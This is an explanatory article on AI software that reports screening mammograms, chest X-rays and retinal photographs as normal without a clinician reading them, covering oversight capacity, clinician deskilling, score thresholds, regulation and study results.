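# AI that clears normal scans without a clinician, and its effect on human oversight

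## What does it mean for AI to clear a scan, and what does overseeing it require?

Autonomous clearing means that an artificial intelligence (AI) system reports a medical scan as normal and no clinician reads it. Developers have built systems that do this for chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and screening mammograms, the breast X-rays that health services regularly offer to women without symptoms. The appeal is clearest in screening because nearly all the scans are normal. Around 97% of screening mammograms are, according to Vara, a Berlin company that in September 2026 announced the first European certification of a product for clearing them. Most organised programmes in Europe have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) points out that this doubles the work even though the vast majority of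 examinations are negative, and that many regions are short of breast radiologists.

AI misses some abnormal scans, as people do, so a service that uses it to clear scans needs a way to find and correct the misses. Much of the unease about clearing concerns the people who would have to do this. Radiologists who stop reading routine scans may lose the expertise they need to catch AI errors on hard ones, and trainees may never gain it.

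### One mammogram, four arrangements

Suppose a woman's mammogram shows a small, faint cancer, and an AI system gives the scan a low suspicion score. Her chances of having the cancer found now depend on where in the screening process the service uses the AI.

Without AI, her scan would get double reading, in which two radiologists look at it, usually without seeing each other's verdict. In Norway, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a scan goes to consensus or arbitration if both readers find it suspicious or if they disagree, so only one of them has to notice a cancer for the scan to be reviewed further. Another reader or a panel then decides whether to recall the woman, which means calling her back for more tests.

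In the most limited use of AI, software outlines suspicious regions, often with a score, and the two radiologists decide as before. The software doesn't mark the faint cancer, and the missing mark may sway the radiologists, but both still look at the whole image.

A service can also let the AI replace one of the two readers, so that a low score counts as a vote for normal. If the AI gives a cancer a low score but the remaining radiologist spots it, the disagreement goes to arbitration. If the radiologist also misses it, the woman gets a normal result. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, sorted 13 studies by how they used AI and found that this design was the most common. They also found a version without arbitration, in which the woman returns for tests if either the AI or the radiologist calls the scan abnormal.

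Under triage, AI scores determine how much human reading each scan gets. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women, one radiologist read scans that scored from 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so every scan had at least one human reader. The faint cancer would have had one, who saw no AI marks on scans with the lowest scores.

In autonomous clearing, the service sets a score below which a scan counts as normal. If a scan from a patient with cancer scores below it, the normal report goes out and no clinician opens the image. Unless the service checks the scan again, doctors will find the cancer at the next screen or, if symptoms appear first, as an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next is due.

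Across the four arrangements, the number of people who look at this cancer is two, one, one and none, and only the last removes everyone who could disagree with the AI. Results from one arrangement do not carry over to another. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* covers one prospective study of AI support, one of replacing a reader and one of triage. It gives a pooled detection figure for the three but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

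### Counting hits and misses

The AI arm of MASAI also gives realistic numbers for the basic measures. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports 6.4 cancers found at screening and 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a specificity of 98.5%. Rounded, 1,000 scans came out like this:

| | Cancer | No cancer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled for more tests | 6.4 | 15 | 21 |
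| Given a normal result | 1.6 | 977 | 979 |
| All | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of scans that are truly abnormal, here 8 in 1,000. The cancer detection rate is 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. Sensitivity is the share of the cancers that screening caught, 6.4 out of 8, or about 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer who got a normal result, 977 out of 992. Negative predictive value is the share of women in the "normal result" row who had no cancer, 977 out of 978.6, or 99.8%.

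In an argument for letting AI clear scans, a high negative predictive value means little unless sensitivity is reported with it. When a disease is rare, the negative predictive value is high almost regardless of what the AI does. A service that told every woman she was healthy without reading any of the 1,000 scans would have a negative predictive value of 99.2% and miss all eight cancers.

All these measures also depend on the reference standard, the judgement or follow-up that a study takes as the truth. In the table, a cancer is counted only if screening found it or it surfaced before the next screen. A slow-growing tumour that meets neither condition is in the "no cancer" column. A study of chest X-rays may instead rely on a panel of radiologists, in which case a scan counts as normal if the whole panel overlooks its abnormality.

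People read every scan in MASAI, so its results do not show how many cancers would be missed if AI cleared scans alone. That number depends heavily on the risk score below which AI clears a scan, since a higher cutoff clears more scans and misses more cancers. Sossavi and colleagues reviewed triage studies, and in those where AI dismissed very-low-risk examinations, it removed between 20% and 70% of scans from the radiologists' list.

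### What oversight consists of

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when they see a need, to make harm rarer or less severe. They say intervening requires the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the control to change it. A service that reads scans needs four things to do this, which together make up its oversight capacity: skill at reading scans, reader hours, information about what the AI has missed, and authority to overrule the AI or stop it.

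A service can have the authority to overrule AI but lack the staff to use it. The European Society of Breast Imaging holds that a radiologist may overrule an AI finding without explaining why in the report (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, *ESR Essentials*). That authority is generous, but it helps only when a radiologist has the scan open. For scans that AI clears on its own, authority means the power to stop the clearing. Vara builds this into its monitoring software, which returns a site to full radiologist reading when warning signals go outside set limits. The site then immediately needs many more hours of radiologists' time. A hospital that has let its radiologist posts lapse would have the authority to take the work back but too few radiologists to do it.

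Information is often the scarcest of the four. Most radiology departments lack the staff and infrastructure to keep evaluating the AI they run, according to *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026). As for skill, the European Union's AI Act requires those who deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan (2026) note in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the Act does not specify how those people are to stay competent once AI does the routine work.

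How much each part matters depends on where the AI goes wrong. Some of its errors, like the faint cancer above, are in cleared scans. No clinician sees these scans on the day, so even a skilled reader cannot catch the errors then. Only monitoring can find them, for instance by tracing interval cancers back to the AI's scores or by re-reading a sample of cleared scans. Sampling is slow because so few cleared scans contain a cancer. For example, if AI cleared 500 of the 1,000 scans and 4% of the eight cancers were among them, about one cleared scan in 1,600 would contain a cancer. A radiologist re-reading cleared scans at random would have to read about that many, on average, to come across one. Monitoring must also detect drift, a change in the AI's performance over time or between sites, which can result from new equipment, new software or a different group of patients.

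The AI can also make errors on scans that it passes on to a reader. It may mark a harmless spot in one breast and miss a cancer in the other, or give a middling score to a clearly suspicious scan. Because a person still examines these scans, her skill may decide whether the woman gets a diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report for one patient, and systemic oversight, in which someone monitors the AI's behaviour over many cases and has it retrained if it drifts.

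Human skill still matters indirectly for the scans the AI clears, because someone has to judge the re-read sample correctly and read every scan if the service switches the AI off.

### The erosion argument

The case that clearing undermines oversight rests on four premises:

1. Clearing removes most normal scans from clinicians' practice.
2. Practice on normal scans sustains the skill that clinicians use on hard scans.
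3. Clinicians need that skill to catch AI errors.
4. Nothing else supplies it.

If all four hold, a service that clears scans is using up the expertise on which its own safety depends.

The idea is much older than medical AI. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She considered a common design in which a machine runs the process and a human operator steps in when something goes wrong. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may have become an inexperienced one. People also recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they build working knowledge of a plant only by acting on it and seeing the results. Yet the operator has to take over when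 the process is behaving strangely and requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge also saw that the problem could take a generation to appear, because the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and their successors would lack that experience.

Some of Bainbridge's argument doesn't apply well to radiology. Her operators also struggled because they had lost track of what the plant was doing in the minutes before the alarm. A mammogram doesn't change from minute to minute, so a radiologist can read it without having monitored anything beforehand. Her points about long-term knowledge and the next generation still apply.

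*Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* raises the possibility that trainees who read fewer routine scans will not develop the judgement that comes from reading many of them. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) makes the same case for pathologists, who examine smears of cells under the microscope. If AI takes the routine part of that work, they may see less of the range of ways cells can look and lose the fluency that lets them notice when the AI is wrong.

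Gan and Gan use a mathematical model of an organisation that pays to keep its staff in practice. The better its automated checker works, the less that practice improves everyday results, so a sensible manager cuts it. In one worked example, a better checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while it is running. When the checker first fails, staff backing up the better one detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff backing up the worse one. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from a real workplace, but they show how good AI could leave staff less able to take over when it fails, even if no one has been careless.

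Each premise can fail by itself. The first is false if the AI clears only 20% of scans, because radiologists then still read most of the normal ones. The second is uncertain, since a reader may need to see thousands of normal breasts to know what an odd one looks like, or may learn little from the ten-thousandth. The third has some support. Human errors often come from fatigue or distraction and AI errors from unfamiliar data or missing context, according to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), so the two overlap only in part and a good reader can catch what the AI missed. The problem described in the fourth looks the easiest to fix. Bainbridge suggested a spell of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, and Gan and Gan likewise allow that designed exercises might replace routine work. For radiologists, the nearest equivalent would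 be practice on old scans with known outcomes.

The word "deskilling" often covers several different problems. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, use it only for the loss of a skill that a clinician once had. They use "upskilling inhibition" for a trainee's failure to acquire a skill because the practice that builds it has gone. Other papers, including *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, call this "never-skilling". A service could have this problem while all its senior readers remained excellent, and it would become apparent when those readers retired.

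Automation bias means following an AI's suggestion when one's own reading would have been right. It involves no loss of skill, so even a highly skilled radiologist can show it. It cannot occur on a scan the AI has cleared, because no clinician reads that scan. Distinguishing automation bias from deskilling requires testing the clinician without the AI. If she now finds the cancer that she missed when using the AI, her skill was intact and she had deferred to the AI. Few studies have made such comparisons, and Natali and colleagues judged in 2025 that conclusive evidence on AI and clinical skill was still limited.

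### The argument for clearing

The opposing argument is that time radiologists spend confirming that normal scans are normal would be better spent on difficult ones. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes interviews with 18 radiologists in Denmark and Kenya, some of whom hoped that AI would filter out normal X-rays and let senior colleagues concentrate on challenging cases. On this view, clearing could even sharpen expertise, since a list with more disease offers more practice at recognising it. But the same radiologists imagined junior colleagues verifying the normal scans that the AI had set aside. That is triage with a human check, and it would leave trainees with a lot of routine reading.

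The other part of the argument is that routine human checks may catch few AI errors anyway, in which case little would be lost by dropping them. Bainbridge's work also supports this side. Citing experiments on vigilance, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators stop monitoring a machine that has long worked well, and if made to keep a log, they can write down the numbers without noticing what they are. Reading mammograms is a more active task than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply directly. But a radiologist who goes through hundreds of scans that an AI has already scored as normal, with perhaps one cancer among them, is in a similar position.

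The two arguments can both be right. Readers might lose some skill when AI clears normal scans, but patients could still be better off if readers use the freed hours to find more cancers than they miss through lost skill. That assumes the hours go to hard scans. A hospital could as easily use them to screen more women with the same staff, or to leave a vacancy unfilled.

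## Where can AI report a scan as normal without a clinician?

Companies may now sell software that clears normal scans without a clinician for diabetic eye disease, chest X-rays and screening mammograms. Only eye screening has software that routinely gives patients a normal result no clinician has checked. A product for chest X-rays has had European approval since March 2022, but it is hard to find a hospital that lets it report alone. The first product for mammograms won approval in September 2026, and its maker does not expect screening programmes to adopt it immediately.

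Much of the gap between approval and use exists because device regulators decide what a company may sell, while radiation rules, screening guidelines and medical law determine who has to read a scan.

### Cervical slides and eyes

Laboratories were using machines to clear some slides without human review long before today's AI. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a scanner called AutoPap for the initial screening of cervical smears. It could set aside up to 25% of slides as needing no further review, and laboratory staff examined the rest.

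Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme made automated grading part of a national service in the early 2010s. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, so people with diabetes have their retinas photographed regularly. Software grades the photographs first. If it finds them clear enough to judge and detects no disease, the patient returns to routine screening. Human graders look only at the other photographs.

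The FDA authorised IDx-DR, which also looks for diabetic retinopathy, in April 2018. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, although AutoPap had been setting slides aside for twenty years. Staff in primary care offices photograph the patient's retinas and upload the images to IDx-DR. According to Retinal Physician, if the image quality is good enough, the software returns either a finding of more than mild retinopathy, with a referral to an eye specialist, or a negative result, with advice to rescreen in 12 months.

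The evidence came from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. The reference standard was much more thorough than the test. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded wide-field stereoscopic photographs and used retinal scans to look for swelling at the centre of the retina. By that standard, 23.8% of participants had more than mild disease. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target. The Hospitalist gives slightly different figures dating from the time of authorisation, 87.4% for sensitivity and 89.5% for specificity.

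These figures imply that, of every 1,000 people like those in the trial, about 30 would have the disease but get a negative result, and about 690 would correctly get a negative result. Roughly one negative result in 24 would be wrong, compared with about one in 600 in the mammography trial MASAI, because the disease being screened for was about thirty times more common in the eye trial. The FDA accepted a system that would miss about one case in eight. That may be tolerable partly because patients whose disease the software misses should be screened again a year later, provided they come back.

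The FDA had no predecessor to compare IDx-DR with, so it used a route for novel devices of low to moderate risk and created a new category. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* names the category "retinal diagnostic software device" and places it in Class II, the middle of the three American risk classes. Other companies have since built similar systems, including AEYE-DS. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) evaluated AEYE-DS in three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

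Researchers have also tested IDx-DR in young people, although its original authorisation covered adults. In the randomised ACCESS trial, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, the system made the diagnosis without human oversight. The examination took 5 to 10 minutes, and the software prompted the operator to retake any inadequate photograph.

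The erosion argument applies less to IDx-DR than to Scotland's software. IDx-DR is used in primary care offices, where staff would not normally have read retinal images, so it takes little practice away from them. It could reduce the number of normal eyes that specialists see, but many of its patients might otherwise have had no examination. Scotland's software took over photographs that trained graders used to read, so it is the closer precedent for what would happen in radiology.

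### Chest X-rays: approved, but still checked

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, makes ChestLink, which looks for chest X-rays with no abnormality and writes the normal report itself. ChestLink received the CE mark, which allows a product onto the European market, in March 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. In a Danish study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, it recognised 99.1% of abnormal X-rays and could have cleared 7.8% of all X-rays in the study.

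Oxipit planned to introduce its software in stages. The company would first run a clinic's own X-rays through the software to see how many it could classify as normal with high confidence, then check how it performed in use, and only then let it report normal X-rays without a clinician. *AI Enters the Radiology Department* (2022) reports that Oxipit aimed to reach the last stage in 2023 and hoped for FDA approval after that.

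Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has stopped short of letting AI report scans without a clinician. It began working with Oxipit in 2018 and at first hoped for complete automated reports. That proved premature because the software could not take in enough of the patient's clinical context, so the partners settled for sorting normal X-rays from abnormal ones. The hospital takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and roughly half are normal. In tests on some 20,000 X-rays, Oxipit's ChestLink software could report 15–20% of them as normal. Each reading takes 3 to 4 minutes, so leaving that share of a year's X-rays unread would save between 170 and 310 hours.

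Leiden does not let AI report scans as normal without a clinician. According to Oxipit's own case study, this is because Dutch medical law and the European AI Act require a physician to validate a result before it reaches the patient or the referring doctor. The hospital is working on rules for override, record-keeping and insurance. It is also exploring whether radiographers or physician assistants could make a first check of the X-rays that the AI has marked as normal, which would keep a person in the process but give radiologists fewer scans to read.

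Other customers have made similar choices, including a hospital in Limassol, Cyprus, which took a package with what Oxipit calls "semi-autonomous reporting". The imaging company Sectra, which now owns Oxipit, also sells the fully autonomous version. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* recommends it to departments that already run the semi-autonomous version and are ready to take normal X-rays off the worklist, but does not name a department that has done so. One may exist, though Sectra would have good reason to advertise it.

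AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes how researchers in Britain compared ChestLink's results with 82,761 existing clinical reports. The study used past X-rays, so no patient's report depended on the software. British hospitals use other chest X-ray AI in daily practice, but as an aid. Queen Victoria Hospital (2026), for instance, introduced a tool that can identify up to 124 findings and helps decide which X-rays a reporting clinician should look at first.

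### Mammograms: approved in September 2026

On 2 September 2026 Vara announced a CE certificate for what it calls autonomous triage. The AI reports the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate covers only organised screening, so it excludes women who have found a lump or are having further tests.

"Screening programmes will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow", Vara wrote of its certificate, adding that they are not meant to. The company expects the certificate to allow larger prospective studies. Before it, no product existed for screening guidelines to permit or forbid. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that availability depends on national guidelines and clinical readiness.

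Caution is reasonable because Vara's best-known study, PRAIM, tested AI as a support for double reading, as The Next Web points out, and did not test clearing scans without a clinician. The study covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the women whose scans they read with it may have differed from the others. Vara also cites seven years of monitoring its software in use. An independent body, which Vara has not named, assessed the application.

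In a second announcement that month, "autonomous" meant that AI replaces only one of two readers, so a radiologist still looks at every mammogram. The South Korean company Lunit is to provide this "autonomous second reading" in Stockholm, according to Hall (2026) in *The Reading Room Podcast*.

### The laws that decide who must read

ChestLink and Vara's product are both certified in Class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes under the EU Medical Device Regulation. To get a certificate, a company must satisfy a notified body, an organisation that a government has appointed to assess devices. The certificate allows the company to sell the product for its stated purpose, but it does not override a country's rules on medical practice.

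The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices of this kind. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, the article also requires two people to verify each match, but it has no such requirement for medical scans. On a plain reading, a service could therefore comply by monitoring the AI and keeping the power to switch it off, without having a clinician open every image.

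That reading is still untested. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed many of its duties. High-risk AI in medical devices now has until 2 August 2028 to comply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The requirement to assign oversight to competent, trained staff takes effect on the same date, so Vara has built its monitoring ahead of the legal deadline. Leiden's reliance on the AI Act looks weaker than its reliance on Dutch medical law, since the Act's oversight duties do not apply yet and may not require a physician to validate each result when they do.

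National rules are the harder obstacle. Germany has long required two physicians to read each screening mammogram independently, so even one human reader would not be enough. Vara's new product conflicts with this traditional rule in the company's largest known market. Half or more of the German screening programme runs on Vara's software, depending on which of the company's figures one uses.

In the United Kingdom, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, or IR(ME)R, cover all X-rays, including mammograms. They require the employer, usually a hospital, to ensure that someone makes and records a clinical evaluation of each exposure. They assign such tasks to suitably trained people whom the employer has authorised. Software can help these people, but it is hard to see how it could qualify as one of them. The UK would probably need to change the regulations, or their official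 interpretation, to let AI clear X-rays alone.

Retinal photographs use ordinary light and cervical slides are viewed under a microscope, so radiation rules of this sort do not cover them. That may be one reason machines began to clear them first.

The United States regulates mammography more tightly than other imaging. In an article for the FDA, Mourad explains that under the Mammography Quality Standards Act, each report must name the physician who interpreted the mammogram. The regulations define that person as a licensed physician with specified training, which rules out a report by AI alone. A change in FDA device policy would not be enough to allow one, because the mammography rules would still require a named physician.

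Those rules also require practice. Under eCFR's *Quality standards*, a new reader must have interpreted at least 240 mammograms under supervision within six months. After that, she must interpret at least 960 in every 24-month period, and if she falls short, she must read more under supervision before she may work independently again. Using AI to clear normal scans could push some readers below this minimum. If AI cleared 60% of the 2,000 mammograms a radiologist would otherwise read in two years, her total would drop to 800, and she would need 160 supervised readings to requalify. The minimum in American law does not by itself show how much practice a reader needs.

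Chest X-rays have no equivalent of the mammography law, so the FDA has more discretion over them. In June 2026 it gave "breakthrough" status to First Read, an AI tool that drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). That status offers a company closer contact with the FDA and faster review, but does not authorise the product for sale. Because First Read's reports are preliminary, a clinician is still responsible for the final one.

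### What radiologists' organisations want

In 2020 the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI in radiology. Their chairs, Howard Fleishon and Bruce Haffty, were responding to an FDA workshop held that February (Oakes, 2020, *Radiologists to FDA*). They named software that identifies normal examinations as an example of what they opposed.

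Fleishon and Haffty pointed to published research suggesting that algorithms often performed poorly when the patient population changed. They noted that hospitals use many kinds of equipment and imaging methods, and that there was no settled way to ensure that an algorithm would keep working over time. An algorithm that replaced a physician would also have to use the available context and notice abnormalities other than the one that prompted the scan. They thought this level of safety was "a long way off" and wanted the FDA to wait until AI had a wider record of safe use under supervision.

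The ACR and RSNA did not oppose all autonomous AI. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that they welcomed software that would search scans for signs of undiagnosed chronic disease, such as osteoporosis or emphysema, and send the results to the patient's care team. This software adds findings to a radiologist's reading, so the patient still has that reading if the software fails. When AI wrongly clears a scan on its own, the patient has no radiologist's reading to fall back on.

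Some of the 2020 objections are weaker today. Companies can now monitor each site continuously, which partly addresses the worry about performance over time. The objection about context still holds, as Leiden's abandoned attempt at full reports suggests. Clearing only normal scans avoids some of this difficulty because a person still reads every doubtful one, but an X-ray that looks normal by itself may not be reassuring when compared with an older one.

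The ACR and RSNA, which had asked the regulator to wait, have since softened their position. In January 2024 they joined the European, Canadian and Australasian societies in a statement on developing and using AI. According to the RSNA, it suggests ways to monitor AI tools and to assess whether they are suitable for "possible autonomous function". The statement does not endorse clearing scans without a clinician, and AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight* reports that the Australian and New Zealand college has since asked its members to supervise AI closely.

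European breast radiologists have supported replacing about one reader at most. Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, thought AI could at least partly take over from one of the two people in double reading, with the other remaining, if services monitored the results rigorously.

Hospital managers can be much keener. At a panel of American hospital chiefs, described in *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*, Sandra Scott of One Brooklyn Health called replacing radiologists with AI a potential "game-changer" for a hospital that serves poor patients. David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, defended AI in breast screening, arguing that for women not at high risk, a negative result is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That is a negative predictive value of 99.97%, which means little without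 the sensitivity. A hospital will also count fewer misses if it does not trace interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

Radiologists have a personal stake in whether AI reads scans alone. Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Hall that many American breast radiologists are now paid by the volume of work they do, and that screening supplies much of it. If AI read the routine mammograms, they could earn less and be left with only complex cases. Amy Patel, who directs a breast centre in Missouri, did not consider autonomous screening inherently a bad idea but questioned whether the evidence and regulation were strong enough to justify removing a human reader. Her question is reasonable even though radiologists have a financial interest in the answer.

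The ACR has meanwhile focused much of its attention on how hospitals run AI. Jeffries (2026) reports in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* that the ACR's council approved practice standards for imaging AI in May 2026, and that its new accreditation programme will assess how facilities choose, introduce and monitor these tools, beginning with 10 pilot sites in 2027. These steps could strengthen the monitoring part of human oversight, whether or not American law ever allows AI to clear scans without a clinician.

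The American College of Radiology (2026) has also taken a position on users' skill. In late 2025 the FDA was considering a manufacturer's request to exempt some AI tools for radiologists from review before sale. The college had urged the government to reject a similar proposal in 2021. This time it proposed conditions, and it strongly supported one already in the request, that the tools should go only to sites whose main users are qualified to interpret the images without them. Almost every radiologist now in practice can meet that condition, having trained by reading scans unaided, but it may be harder for those who train after AI clearing becomes routine.

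## How does AI decide that a chest X-ray is normal, and what does it miss?

Software that clears chest X-rays scores each image for how likely it is to be abnormal and reports the lowest-scoring ones as normal. Developers often call this group "high-confidence normal". Someone has to choose the cutoff score, which determines how much reading the software saves and how many abnormal scans it wrongly clears. In two large British studies with cautious settings, roughly one cleared scan in 400 to 700 had a clinically significant abnormality. Radiologists had also reported those scans, so no patient's care depended on the software.

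### From a score to a normal report

The British company Behold.ai makes a fairly typical system, which its staff describe in *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023). The developers trained several neural networks on about 150,000 chest X-rays, which radiologists had labelled with any of 45 kinds of abnormality or with none. Each network gives a new X-ray a score between 0 (normal) and 1 (abnormal), and the software averages the scores. If the average is below a set threshold, the software writes a report saying the X-ray is normal. It uses only the image, so a patient's cough or history of cancer doesn't affect the score.

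Behold.ai set a separate threshold for each of the two hospital trusts in the study, after scoring about 1,000 earlier X-rays from each. A threshold that suits one hospital may be wrong for another with different equipment or sicker patients.

Many other products look for particular abnormalities and were not designed to recognise normal scans, but researchers can convert their output into a single score. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) used software from Lunit that scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100. They took the highest of the ten scores and treated the scan as normal if that score was low.

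This method can miss abnormalities that are not on the list, because they may not raise any of the scores. In the Dutch study, the software cleared an X-ray showing a mass at the hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung. Schalekamp and colleagues suspect that it missed the mass because it checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest.

### What a higher threshold costs

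Schalekamp and colleagues tested a deliberately cautious threshold and the manufacturer's default, which is meant for finding abnormalities, on the same 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. Three chest radiologists judged what each scan really showed.

| | Cautious threshold | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Scans cleared | 314 | 753 |
| No abnormality | 254 | 442 |
| Harmless finding, such as a medical device | 45 | 202 |
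| Clinically relevant finding, such as an enlarged heart | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent finding, such as a lung mass | 4 | 28 |

Neither threshold cleared any of the 19 scans with a critical finding, such as a collapsed lung. But the default cleared 439 more scans than the cautious setting, and 24 of those (one in 18) had an urgent finding, compared with one in 79 of the 314 scans cleared at the cautious setting. Raising the threshold adds scans that the software rates as more suspicious, so the added scans are more likely to have an urgent finding.

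In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), a Danish group led by the radiologist Louis Plesner also found diminishing returns from letting the AI miss more abnormal scans in order to clear more normal ones. Of 1,961 X-rays, 1,231 had a finding worth acting on or noting and 730 did not. With the threshold set for 99.9% sensitivity, the AI missed about one abnormal scan and cleared 179 normal ones. At 99.0% it missed about 12 and cleared 344, and at 98.0% it missed about 25 and cleared 385. Lowering sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% therefore cleared about 15 more normal scans for each extra miss, while lowering it further to 98.0% cleared only about three more per miss.

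The share of reading time saved is also smaller than the share of scans cleared. Normal X-rays are the quickest to read, as Schalekamp and colleagues point out, and the radiologist still reads the difficult ones, which take longer.

### Why prevalence changes the odds

Plesner's group had tested ChestLink, the Oxipit product with European approval, a year earlier in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. That study covered 1,529 patients at four hospitals in and around Copenhagen, with three chest radiologists providing the reference standard:

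| | Abnormal | Normal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left for a radiologist | 1,090 | 309 | 1,399 |
| Cleared by AI | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| All | 1,100 | 429 | 1,529 |

ChestLink's sensitivity was 99.1%, but 10 of the 130 scans it cleared were abnormal, giving a negative predictive value of 92%. The study's clearing rate of 7.8% includes only the 120 normal scans. With the 10 abnormal ones included, ChestLink cleared 8.5% of the scans.

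The negative predictive value was low because 72% of these hospital patients had an abnormal X-ray. Suppose a service screened 100,000 people, of whom 1% had an abnormal X-ray, and ChestLink performed as it did in Copenhagen. It would miss about 9 of the 1,000 abnormal scans and clear 28% of the 99,000 normal ones. About one in 3,000 of the roughly 27,700 cleared scans would be abnormal. The negative predictive value would rise to 99.97%, but only because a smaller share of the people scanned had an abnormal X-ray.

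The AI would probably also perform differently on people who feel well. Their disease may be earlier and fainter, which makes it harder to detect, but their normal scans may be easier to clear because they show fewer old scars and implants. In the Danish study, ChestLink correctly cleared 11.6% of outpatients' X-rays, compared with 7.8% overall, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*. Part of that difference is because a larger share of outpatients' scans were normal.

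### Clearing rates from 8% to 99.8%

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, January 2026) reviews 11 studies and reports that AI cleared between 15.0% and 99.8% of X-rays. The pooled sensitivity was 97.8%.

The 99.8% figure comes from an Indian study of just over a million X-rays, of which only 0.3% were abnormal. The software cleared nearly all of them, including 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones. Its negative predictive value was still 99.9%, although it had missed a third of the abnormal X-rays.

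The bottom of the range is also misleading. For most studies, the review gives the share of all X-rays that AI cleared, but for the Danish ChestLink study and Schalekamp and colleagues, it gives the share of normal X-rays that AI cleared. The Danish study's figure is 28% of normal X-rays but only about 8% of all X-rays, which makes it the lowest of the 11 studies when all are measured the same way.

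Vasilev and colleagues' review treats a Moscow study, which Vasilev and Bazhin co-wrote, as the practical benchmark. The AI in that study cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays. According to the review's figures, it cleared all 315,201 normal scans. No reader is likely to be that good, and more plausibly the researchers counted as abnormal every scan the AI did not clear. If so, the figures cannot show how many normal scans the AI failed to clear.

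The review concludes that AI is ready to clear chest X-rays in clinical practice. That is hard to reconcile with its own ratings of the evidence, which were low certainty overall and a high risk of bias in five of the 11 studies. Only two studies were prospective, meaning they followed new scans as they came in.

### Larger British studies

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent test, a 12-month silent trial at five National Health Service (NHS) hospital sites. In a silent trial, software analyses new scans in the background without affecting patients' care. Annalise's software analysed 63,083 adult chest X-rays and classified 12,422 (20%) as normal.

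Storey and colleagues compared the AI's results with radiologists' reports, which a separate language program had sorted into normal and abnormal. Against these labels, the AI had a sensitivity of 97% and a negative predictive value of 94%. These percentages imply that about 750 of the scans it called normal had a report labelled abnormal. Experts who reviewed the disagreements attributed 412 to labelling errors by the language program and judged 31 to be clinically significant misses by the AI.

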